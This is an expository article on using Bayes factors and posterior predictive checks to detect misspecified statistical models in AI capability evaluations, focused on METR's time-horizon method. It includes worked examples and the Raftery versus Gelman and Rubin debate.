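# Posterior predictive checks and Bayes factors for detecting a wrong statistical model in AI capability evaluations

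## How a capability evaluation depends on a statistical model

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, score its attempts, and use the scores to support a claim, such as that the system can answer a certain kind of question, that it is more capable than its predecessor, or that similar systems will handle month-long projects by a certain date. Many developers of the most advanced systems have committed to using these evaluations to decide what safeguards their products need. Drawing such a claim from scores requires a statistical model, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible data set. The model usually includes unknown quantities, called parameters, which evaluators estimate from the data. A poorly chosen model can invalidate the claim even if every test was run correctly.

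Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to unknown quantities and revises them as evidence comes in, has two tools for detecting a badly chosen model. The Bayes factor compares two models by the probability each assigned to the observed data before being fitted to it. The posterior predictive check simulates new data from a single fitted model and looks for differences between the simulations and the real data. A model can have a higher Bayes factor than every alternative tested and still fail a predictive check. Many analysts prefer instead to score each model's predictions on data that weren't used to fit it.

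In AI research, the word "model" also means the AI itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses "model" only for statistical models and calls the systems under test "AIs", a convention worth copying.

### What the evaluators record

The best-documented example comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AIs can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The later suite has 228, which METR groups into 79 families of similar tasks. One of the easiest is to identify which of four file names is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

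Skilled professionals are timed on most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's "human time". For the 29% of tasks without a usable time, an expert's estimate is used instead. These estimates are concentrated among the hardest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Each AI then attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs, and the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls for six. Every run is recorded as a pass or a fail, and graded scores are converted using a threshold set at human performance. The resulting table has one row per run, with the AI, the task, the outcome and how long the task takes humans. Release dates are listed separately.

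By itself this table supports only statements like "this AI passed this task on five of six tries". Anything broader needs assumptions about

- how results vary between runs and between tasks,
- how the chance of success depends on the AI's ability and the task's difficulty, and
- how ability changes with release date.

### Variation between runs and between tasks

Suppose an AI passes half of its runs on two-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the other half. METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI system from 2025, fall in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

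The precision of a measured pass rate depends on whether repeated runs on the same task are independent. Eight runs on each of 228 tasks give 1,824 results. If all the results are independent, the standard error on a 50% pass rate is about 1.2 percentage points. If the eight runs on a task always agree, there are effectively only 228 independent results, and the standard error is about 3.3 points.

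The meaning of a pass rate also depends on which questions it is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on one fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The same score has a wider margin of error as an estimate of generalized accuracy because the questions are then only a sample. Averages can also hide different kinds of variation. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of AIs averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the AIs were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical validity, they were less consistent on any given question, but their performance differed less between questions.

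METR partly accounts for the similarity between tasks by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. For error bars, METR uses the bootstrap, redrawing families, tasks and runs at random from the data and refitting thousands of times. The fit treats runs as independent once human time is known. Nguyen and Fithian call that assumption "certainly wrong", but add that the fitted curve may still be sound.

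### The success curve and the time horizon

An AI's success curve gives its probability of completing a task as a function of the task's human time. METR assumes that the curve has this shape:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, and $h$ and $\beta$ are parameters that METR estimates separately for each AI. The logistic sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the AI succeeds half the time, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time. METR (2026) published a note to correct the misreading that it is the length of time an AI can work unattended. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

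METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood: it searches for the $h$ and $\beta$ that give the recorded passes and failures the highest (weighted) probability. Those two numbers then fix the horizon at every other success rate. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so $\beta(\log h - \log t) = \log 4$, and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. METR's figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6 with natural logarithms. Then $1/\beta$ is about 1.67, $(1/4)^{1.67}$ is about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is $719 \times 0.099$, or roughly 71 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. An AI with the same 50% horizon and a $\beta$ of 1 would have an 80% horizon of three hours.

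The estimated horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve as AIs succeed at more of the longest tasks in the suite. With the values above, the curve still gives Opus 4.6 a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, and METR has no tasks longer than that, so there are no data where the curve should drop towards zero. Using other reasonable curves changes this AI's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

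Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon as the human time at which the success curve crosses the stated probability. They require only that the curve falls steadily, so it doesn't have to be logistic. METR's formula is one of many candidates for the curve.

### Estimating difficulty from the results

METR takes a task's difficulty to be the logarithm of its human time. An item response model, a tool that psychologists developed for scoring exams, needs no stopwatch, because it estimates difficulty from the passes and failures themselves. Its basic form is

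$$p = \sigma\big(a(C - D)\big)$$

where $C$ is the AI's ability, $D$ is the task's difficulty and $a$ is a slope. An AI whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, all tasks share one slope. Setting $C = \log h$ and $D = \log t$ gives back METR's formula, except that METR attaches the slope to the AI, where item response models usually attach it to the task.

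*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It uses 1,324 scores covering 179 AIs and 38 benchmarks to estimate one capability number per AI, plus a difficulty and a slope per benchmark. The scores alone don't determine these numbers, because adding the same constant to every $C$ and every $D$ changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all the slopes while halving all the capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 at its high setting has a capability of 2.65 and the GPT-4 of March 2023 has 1.60, but these figures mean little except in relation to each other.

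Unlike the choice of scale, the assumption that a single number can summarise an AI is not harmless. Ho and colleagues say outright that it is false, but they adopt it to see whether the simplest version of the model gives informative results.

### From abilities to a forecast

Release dates come in only after METR has a horizon for each AI. The second stage is a straight-line fit,

$$\log h = c + g\,d$$

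where $d$ is the AI's release date and $g$ the growth rate. A straight line on the log scale is exponential growth, with a doubling time of $(\log 2)/g$. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Extending the line, they expected AIs to pass a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that an advantage of the two-stage method is that its first stage never uses release dates, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the estimates and not something imposed by the success curves. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the slope of the line than in any one horizon. An unusually easy selection of tasks would raise every AI's horizon together and leave the slope largely unchanged.

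But the slope depends on the start date of the data used to fit the line. With the enlarged suite, METR got a doubling time of 196 days for AIs released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A working month is 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which would take about two years at the slowest of these rates and eleven months at the fastest.

Ho and colleagues also extrapolate their capability numbers. The best AIs gained about 0.55 units a year, and extending that trend in a straight line gives a leading score of around 4.4 by October 2028. Neither their benchmark scores nor METR's runs include data from 2028, so the forecast comes entirely from the trend model, the curve the analyst chose to fit against release date.

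### Prior, posterior and the data a model predicts

METR's fit returns a single best pair of values for each AI. A Bayesian fit returns a probability distribution over all possible values. It starts from a prior, $p(\theta)$, which spreads probability over the parameters $\theta$ before the data come in. The likelihood, $p(y \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the data $y$ under given parameter values. Multiplying them gives the posterior, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, write it as

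$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)$$

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that the prior is as much a part of a Bayesian model as the likelihood, and just as testable. A prior can also be implicit. Until March 2026, METR's fitting code penalized $\beta^2$, which has the same effect as a normal prior on the slope $\beta$ centred on zero. The penalty made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

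A model with a prior makes predictions before it meets any data. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the prior predictive distribution:

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

To simulate from the prior predictive distribution $p(y)$, one draws parameter values from the prior and then draws data using those values. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a guide for users of the statistics software Stan, does this for a model of football scores with a prior that many would think uninformative. Most of the simulated matches end with goal differences in the thousands. A model's marginal likelihood is the value of $p(y)$ at the observed data, and the Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods.

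Averaging over the posterior instead gives the posterior predictive distribution, which describes the data a fitted model would expect from a repeat of the same study:

$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta$$

The prior and posterior predictive distributions can differ widely. Suppose an AI attempts one task eight times, and the prior treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The prior predictive distribution then gives each possible number of passes, from zero to eight, a probability of one in nine, or about 11%. If the AI passes six times, the posterior predictive probability of no passes in another eight attempts is about 0.2%. Bayes factors use the prior predictive distribution and posterior predictive checks use the posterior one, so the two methods can test the same model by quite different predictions.

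### When no candidate is right

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the standard definition that a model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the process that produced the data. Suppose an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, except between two and thirty minutes, where it hardly changes. No choice of $h$ and $\beta$ can reproduce that plateau. More data weakens the influence of a poor prior but generally doesn't fix misspecification. More runs on the same tasks would give a more precise estimate of the best-fitting curve, which would still be wrong.

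A model comparison starts from a candidate set, the fixed list of models under consideration. In 1994, the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified such comparisons by how the true data-generating process relates to that set, and *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) restates their terms. In an M-closed problem, the true process is in the candidate set, though nobody knows which candidate it is. In an M-open problem, it is not in the set, and nobody can write it down. In an M-complete problem, the intermediate class, analysts can conceive of the true process but cannot practically use it. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not fully agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open.

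Capability evaluations look M-open under any of these definitions. Whether an AI fixes a particular bug depends on its training data, the wording of the instructions, the tools it has and chance events early in the run. Nobody has a formula for how these factors determine the result, and people who fit a two-parameter curve to the results don't believe it is the true model.

### Best, adequate, and good outside the data

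Three questions about a statistical model are easy to confuse: whether it is the best of the candidates, whether it is adequate, and whether it will hold outside the data. METR defends its exponential trend by comparing it with linear and hyperbolic trends on AIs released up to March 2025. The exponential fits much better than either, which shows that it is the best of the three but not that it is adequate or will hold outside the data.

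Whether the model is adequate depends on whether the actual horizons scatter around the line as the model implies. Kwa and colleagues found reason to doubt that they do, because OpenAI's o3, the most capable AI they tested, lay further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Comparing three candidate models could not have shown whether any was adequate, since all of them might have fit o3 poorly. Gelman, Meng and Stern argued in 1996 that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should at least check whether the model summarizes the data reasonably, because an analysis that takes a far-fetched model for granted can badly mislead.

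Even an adequate model may fail outside the data it was fitted to, which means future dates for a trend model, and for a success curve means tasks longer than 30 hours or work other than the software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that make up most of METR's suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits straight lines to METR's log horizons and extends them to the dates when AIs would reach horizons of a working day, week, month and year. It also fits the line to older AIs alone and compares the predictions with later AIs. This is a harder test than checking the fit to past data, but the paper warns that it "cannot validate the future path".

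## The case for Bayes factors

Bayes factors are used to judge which candidate model is best. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, introduced them in 1935 to measure how strongly data support one scientific theory over another. Alan Turing independently arrived at the same idea at about the same time. Kass and Raftery (1995) reviewed the method in *Bayes Factors* and applied it to problems from genetics to basketball. Its best-known advocates in psychology are Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Richard Morey and Jeffrey Rouder. In this tradition, data support a model to the extent that the model had given them a higher probability in advance than its rivals did.

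### Derivation from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule applies to whole models as well as to parameters. If $M_1$ has prior probability $p(M_1)$, its probability after the data $y$ is

$$p(M_1 \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_1)\,p(M_1)}{p(y)}$$

Dividing by the same expression for $M_2$ cancels $p(y)$:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid y)}{p(M_2 \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid M_1)}{p(y \mid M_2)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, and the last fraction is the prior odds. The fraction between them is the Bayes factor $B_{12}$, the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. A Bayes factor of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, and a sceptic's odds of 1 to 100 into 1 to 10. People who disagree about the prior odds can still agree on the Bayes factor if they accept the same prior for each model's parameters.

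The Bayes factor penalises flexibility because each marginal likelihood is an average over the prior, which includes parameter values that fit badly. Maximum likelihood would use only the best-fitting values.

### Why flexibility lowers the marginal likelihood

For the AI that attempts one task eight times, we can again compare two models of the number of passes. The fixed model sets the success probability at 50%. The free model uses the even prior from earlier, which gives each possible count a probability of 11.1%.

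Suppose the AI passes six times. The fixed model gave that result a probability of 10.9%, so the Bayes factor is almost exactly 1 and the data don't favor either model. A comparison of best fits would instead favor the free model, which gives six passes a probability of 31% when its success probability is set to 75%, nearly three times the fixed model's figure. The free model's best fit is always at least as good as the fixed model's, because the free model includes the fixed model as a special case.

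The Bayes factor can favour the fixed model over the free one because each model's probabilities for all possible results must add up to one. The free model spreads its probability evenly over nine results, while the fixed model concentrates it on counts near four. The Bayes factor therefore penalises the extra parameter without anyone having to choose a penalty. If the AI passes four times, the Bayes factor is 2.5 in favour of the fixed model. If it passes all eight, the Bayes factor is 28 in favour of the free one.

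### The marginal likelihood as a record of predictions

The probability of a whole data set is the probability of the first result, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. On the log scale the product becomes a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, M)$$

Each term scores a prediction of the next result from the results so far. In the free model, the probability of a pass after $s$ passes in $m$ attempts is $(s+1)/(m+2)$. Suppose the eight attempts go pass, pass, fail, pass, pass, pass, fail, pass. The free model's probabilities for what happened are then

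$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{9} = \tfrac{1}{252}$$

The fixed model gives each result a probability of one half, so the product over all eight results is 1/256. The free model gives a higher probability than the fixed model to every pass after the first but half the probability to each failure, and these differences nearly cancel in the product. Any other order of six passes and two failures gives the same products.

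Kass and Raftery value this decomposition because it gives the Bayes factor a meaning even for someone who thinks neither model is true. The log Bayes factor is the difference between the two models' predictive scores, so it favors the model that predicted the data better. However, the scores include the first observation, which each model must predict from its prior alone. A model with a very vague prior can score so badly on the first few observations that its total never catches up.

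### How large a Bayes factor should be

Jeffreys proposed a verbal scale, which Kass and Raftery simplified and then revised.

| Jeffreys' scale | Label | 1995 revision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Over 100 | Decisive | Over 150 | Very strong |

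The labels are rough descriptions. Kass and Raftery say the right standard may depend on the context, and they mention a proposal that forensic evidence should reach posterior odds of 1,000 to 1 before it can settle a criminal case alone. A threshold of 1 has a firmer justification. In *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, Raftery (1995) cites Jeffreys's result that if each of two hypotheses is true half the time, choosing the one the Bayes factor favours minimises the total rate of false rejections and false acceptances.

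Unlike a significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for a simple hypothesis. Kass collected the basketball player Larry Bird's shooting percentages for 44 games, which ranged from 21% to 92%. A standard test did not reject the hypothesis that every shot had the same chance of going in, but this could have been because the hypothesis was true or because there were too few games. To tell these apart, Kass and Raftery set up an alternative in which Bird's chance of scoring varies from game to game, and compared how well the two models predict the percentages.

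Bayes factors can also compare models that aren't special cases of one another. For high-ozone days in Houston, Kass and Raftery compared a constant rate, a gradual decline and an abrupt drop, and they knew of no classical test of the gradual decline against the abrupt drop. Choosing between exponential and hyperbolic growth in time horizons is a similar problem, because neither model is a special case of the other.

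### Keeping a model until a better one appears

Jeffreys held that scientists should not abandon a model until they have a better one. He observed that there were always some discrepancies from the law of gravitation, so a modern significance test would have rejected it at every point in its history without providing a replacement. Astronomers rightly kept using the best law they had.

Kass and Raftery defend this view against the complaint that no theory is exactly true. They argue that calling a theory correct means that its errors are too small to matter for the purpose at hand. Adding parameters to absorb known errors may not help in a new situation, and one way to find out is to compare the predictions of the simpler and more complicated theories. They accept that checks with no stated alternative can guide the search for a better model. They also share the worry that analysts sometimes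 accept a poor model because its rivals are worse. A Bayes factor cannot rule that out, because multiplying both marginal likelihoods by a millionth leaves it unchanged.

With enough data, the Bayes factor identifies the true model if it is among the candidates. Chib and Kuffner (2016), in *Bayes Factor Consistency*, call a Bayes factor consistent if $B_{12}$ grows without limit when $M_1$ contains the true distribution and shrinks to zero when $M_2$ does. If one model is a special case of the other and both contain the truth, the Bayes factor should favour the smaller one. Evidence for the smaller model builds up much more slowly than evidence for the larger one. If an AI passes exactly 50 of 100 attempts, the Bayes factor favours the fixed model by only 8 to 1. If it passes 75, the Bayes factor favours the free model by more than 50,000 to 1. These guarantees apply only in the M-closed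 case. In an M-open problem, where none of the candidates is true, a comparison can at most identify the closest one.

### Calculating the marginal likelihood

The integral has an exact solution in the eight-attempt example, but not in most realistic models. An item response model for METR's suite has a difficulty for each of 228 tasks and an ability for each AI, and the integral runs over all of them. The simplest estimate, the average likelihood of parameter values drawn from the prior, is unreliable when the data are informative, because nearly all the draws fit terribly and a few dominate the average. Bridge sampling, a newer method, estimates the integral from posterior draws, which fitting software already produces.

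Errors in such a calculation are hard to spot because the correct answer is usually unknown. Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025), in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation*, test the software on simulated data. They pick a model at random, draw parameters from its prior, simulate a data set and have the software calculate each model's posterior probability. Across many repetitions, a model given a 70% probability should have generated the data 70% of the time. Software that ignored the data and returned the prior probabilities would pass this test, so they add another that checks whether the parameters used to simulate each data set look like typical draws from the posterior. Two widely used packages, bridgesampling and Morey and Rouder's BayesFactor, passed every check on the models they tried.

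Many analysts avoid the integral by using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rests on the approximation

$$\log p(y \mid M) \approx \log p(y \mid \hat\theta, M) - \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting parameter value, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations. The formula contains no prior, but Raftery shows that it is most accurate for a prior that carries about as much information as one observation.

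Analysts still have to decide what counts as an observation. For pass-or-fail data, Raftery counts individual trials, but he suggests reducing $n$ when the sampling is less efficient than simple random sampling. By that reasoning, eight runs on each of METR's 228 tasks could count as between 228 and 1,824 observations, depending on how closely repeated runs of the same task agree. The choice can change the penalty on an extra parameter by about one unit of log Bayes factor, which changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 2.8.

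### Raftery against Gelman and Rubin

Raftery recommended BIC to sociologists because significance tests were rejecting every simple model that sociologists fitted to large surveys. His main example is a table of 113,556 men in 16 countries, classified by their own occupation and their father's. One model, quasi-symmetry, implies that the pattern of movement between white-collar, blue-collar and farm work is the same in each country, though the amount of movement can differ. It accounts for 99.7% of the association between fathers' and sons' occupations, but a standard test overwhelmingly rejects it in favour of the saturated model, which fits every cell of the table exactly.

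The saturated model improves the fit by 150 on the scale of twice the log-likelihood, but it uses 16 more parameters. The BIC penalty for them is $16 \times \log 113{,}556$, or about 186. The difference of 36 in favour of quasi-symmetry corresponds to a Bayes factor of roughly 66 million. Raftery thought the test addressed the wrong question. He wrote that "we should be comparing the models" instead of looking for minor discrepancies in one of them.

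Gelman and Rubin (1995), in *Avoiding Model Selection in Bayesian Social Research*, agreed that quasi-symmetry was useful but objected that Raftery "promises the impossible". They argued that whether a model is good enough depends on its purpose, which BIC does not take into account. The misfit is negligible next to ordinary random variation if the aim is broad prediction, but it is the subject of the study if the aim is to learn how particular countries depart from the common pattern. They would report the simple model along with its errors, and judge whether those errors matter by comparing the data with simulations from the fitted model. Raftery replied in *Model Selection is Unavoidable in Social Research*.

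Gelman and Rubin also gave an example in which 100,000 observations with a standard deviation of 1 have a mean of 0.01. That mean is 3.16 standard errors from zero, with a P-value of 0.0016, but BIC gives a probability of 0.68 that the true mean is exactly zero. They blamed an improper prior, one that spreads its weight evenly over the whole number line and so doesn't add up to one.

A proper normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 also gives 0.68, so that diagnosis is not quite right. The problem is the prior's width, which makes a typical nonzero mean about a hundred times larger than the one observed. Weakliem (1999), in *A Critique of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, later made the related point that a Bayes factor from BIC may differ from one based on a prior the analyst would choose. The objection about purpose applies to any Bayes factor, but the numerical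 example is evidence only against using this prior where large effects are implausible. Gelman and Rubin themselves listed exact Bayes factors with proper priors among the legitimate Bayesian methods.

### Sensitivity to the prior

The same difficulty arises in asking whether AI progress is accelerating. Suppose an analyst adds curvature to the straight-line trend in log time horizons:

$$\log_2 h = c + g\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}k\,d^2$$

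Here $d$ is the release date in years, $g$ is the growth rate at $d = 0$ in doublings a year, and $k$ is the amount by which that rate rises each year. If $k = 0$, growth is exponential. Suppose the analyst estimates $k$ at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1. The estimate is $z = 2.5$ standard errors from zero, and a significance test gives a P-value of about 0.012.

For a Bayes factor, the curved model needs a prior on $k$. Let it be normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of $r$ standard errors. If there is no curvature, the estimate varies around zero with a variance of one squared standard error. Under the curved model, its variance is $1 + r^2$ in the same units, because the true $k$ varies as well. Dividing the first normal density by the second, at the observed estimate, gives the Bayes factor for no curvature:

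$$B_{01} = \sqrt{1+r^2}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}\right)$$

| $r$ | Prior standard deviation of $k$ | Bayes factor for no curvature | Estimate of $k$ under the curved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.13 ± 0.07 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 ± 0.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.4 | 0.25 ± 0.10 |

With $r = 1$, the data favour acceleration by 3.4 to 1, but with $r = 100$ they favour a straight line by 4.4 to 1. Going from $r = 10$ to $r = 100$ reverses the conclusion but barely changes the estimate of $k$, so an analyst who looked only at the estimate would think the choice of prior hardly matters. As $r$ grows, the exponential term levels off but the square root keeps growing, so a wide enough prior will make the Bayes factor favour a straight line, whatever the estimate of $k$. This is Bartlett's paradox, named after the statistician who described it in 1957. Jeffreys knew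 of this problem and accepted that the prior on a parameter being tested must not be too wide.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of Bayes factors reply that an analyst should choose a prior that reflects what is known. METR's trend since 2019 is about 1.9 doublings a year. Under a prior with $r = 100$, it would be unremarkable for growth to change within a single year from two doublings a year to twelve, or to eight halvings. Hardly anyone who studies AI progress believes that, so the factor of 4.4 computed with that prior is irrelevant.

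Reasonable people will still choose different priors, and Kass and Raftery recommend recalculating the Bayes factor over a range of them. In one of their examples, 20 people each attempted 50 database queries. One model explained the errors by the number of conditions in the query, and the other by the query's complexity. The priors involved 15 settings, some of them "really rough guesswork". An approximate calculation favoured the complexity model by 8 to 1, and a more careful one favoured it by 10.8 to 1. The researchers then varied the settings to produce about ten million alternative priors. After they discarded the unreasonable ones, the lowest Bayes factor was 3, and they reported some, but not strong, evidence for the complexity model.

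In the acceleration example, the same exercise gives a Bayes factor for no curvature between 0.18 and 0.89 for any $r$ from 0.5 to 20, so the data always favour acceleration. But no normal prior centred on zero can raise the evidence for acceleration above 5.5 to 1, which is weaker than many readers would infer from a P-value of 0.012.

A more fundamental reply is that the prior is part of the model, so changing the prior changes the model and its predictions. The claim that progress is accelerating predicts very little until someone specifies by how much, and a comparison of predictions ought to depend on that amount. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, accordingly favour methods that use Bayes' rule both to estimate parameters and to compare models over cross-validation. This reply is sound if the analyst means the prior as a serious prediction, but it doesn't justify the many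 Bayes factors that use a deliberately vague prior, chosen because it would have little effect on the parameter estimates.

When priors are weak, Gelman (2016) prefers to put the candidate models inside one larger model (*Avoiding model selection in Bayesian social research*, a blog post named after the 1995 paper). Here that would mean keeping $k$ in the model and reporting 0.25 ± 0.10, without giving a probability that it is exactly zero. The choice between this approach and a Bayes factor depends partly on whether "no curvature" is a hypothesis worth testing. Kass and Raftery point out that an exact zero is a good approximation to a narrow range around zero, provided the range is less than about half a standard error wide. In the example, "no curvature" can therefore stand for any $k$ within about 0.025 of zero. This range narrows as more AIs are added to the data and the standard error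 shrinks.

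## The case for posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check tests a single model against the data, without comparing it to a rival. The statisticians who developed these checks, chiefly George Box, Donald Rubin and Andrew Gelman, assume that every model in use is false. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Cosma Shalizi write that a fairly moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model now used in social science. Proving a model false therefore achieves little, and these statisticians instead want to know where it fails and whether that failure would undermine the conclusions people draw from it.

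### Estimation and criticism

Box set out the theory in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, restated it as a division of labour between two kinds of inference. Estimation takes a model for granted and works out its parameters. Criticism asks whether the data could plausibly have come from that model. Both start from the joint distribution of data and parameters:

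$$p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\,p(y)$$

All estimation uses the posterior, $p(\theta \mid y)$, which is computed as if the model were true and so carries no information about whether the model is adequate. Box used the prior predictive distribution, $p(y)$, to criticize models. In his prior predictive check, a model is in doubt if the observed data, or some feature of them, are unusually improbable under $p(y)$.

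Box's example has ten trials and a prior centred on a 20% success rate, with as much weight as 20 earlier trials. If three trials succeed, results at least as improbable as that one have a total probability of 0.42 under the model, so nothing looks wrong. If eight succeed, the total is 0.0013. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior with a mean of 40%, far from both the prior's 20% and the data's 80%, and the calculation gives no sign that the two conflict.

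Box's check works here because the prior was a serious prediction. In *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) give an example where it isn't. They take 100 observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior spreads that mean evenly from −100,000 to 100,000. The observations average 5.1, and the largest absolute value is 8.1. That value is extremely small under the prior predictive distribution, but only a little high for 100 draws centred on 5.1, and the vague prior doesn't harm the estimate of the mean. Box's check uses the same $p(y)$ as the Bayes factor, so it shares the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior.

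The posterior predictive check replaces $p(y)$ with the distribution of new data from the fitted model. In the same example, about 15% of data sets simulated this way have a largest value above 8.1. Rubin, who formally defined this version of the check, argued in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984) that applied Bayesians need more tools than Bayes' rule, including calculations of how often a result would occur in repetitions of a study.

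### How a check works

For a capability evaluation, the procedure is:

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Use them to simulate a data set of the same shape as the real one, with the same AIs, tasks and number of runs.
3. Compute a test statistic $T$, a number that captures the feature of interest.
4. Repeat these steps a few thousand times.
5. Compare the simulated values of $T$ with the value in the real data.

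The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations in which $T$ is at least as large as in the real data:

$$p_B = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big)$$

A value near 0 or 1 means the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. A value near 0.5 means only that this feature is unsurprising under the model. The value is not the probability that the model is true.

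In *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, Gelman (2011) applies the procedure to a series of 20 outcomes: two successes, five failures, five successes and eight failures. The model treats the outcomes as independent, with the same unknown chance of success and a uniform prior on that chance. The test statistic is the number of switches between success and failure. The real series has three switches, while series simulated from the fitted model average about 8.4, so the real outcomes come in longer streaks than the model predicts. The two-sided p-value is 0.03.

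A check on the number of successes would have missed the problem, because the analyst estimated the chance of success from that number. The expected number under the fitted model is 7.3, and the series has 7. Similarly, fitting METR's success curve by maximum likelihood makes each AI's expected number of passes equal its observed number, when both are counted with METR's weights. A check on the overall pass rate would therefore miss the problem even if the curve had the wrong shape.

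Even when a posterior predictive check can fail, fitting the model first makes failure less likely. In Box's example with eight successes, the posterior predictive p-value is 0.026, twenty times the prior predictive p-value, because the posterior has already moved towards the data. Critics object that such checks use the data twice. Gelman doesn't consider low power to reject a problem, since a check with low power concerns a feature that the model fits almost automatically.

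The analyst must also decide what a repeat of the study would hold fixed. The steps above keep the same tasks, but if the model treats tasks as a sample from a wider population, step 2 can also draw new ones. Keeping the same tasks tests how well the model describes one benchmark, while drawing new ones tests how well it describes the wider population, which matters more for a claim about generalized accuracy.

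### Discrepancies and graphs

A test statistic can depend on the parameters as well as the data. Gelman and colleagues call such a quantity a discrepancy. Their standard example adds up the squared gaps between the data and the model's expectations, each scaled by its variance:

$$X^2(y, \theta) = \sum_i \frac{\big(y_i - \mathrm{E}(y_i \mid \theta)\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y_i \mid \theta)}$$

For each posterior draw of $\theta$, the analyst computes this discrepancy for both the real data and the simulated data. The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated data are at least as far from expectation as the real data. This avoids refitting the model to every simulated data set, which a comparison of best fits would require.

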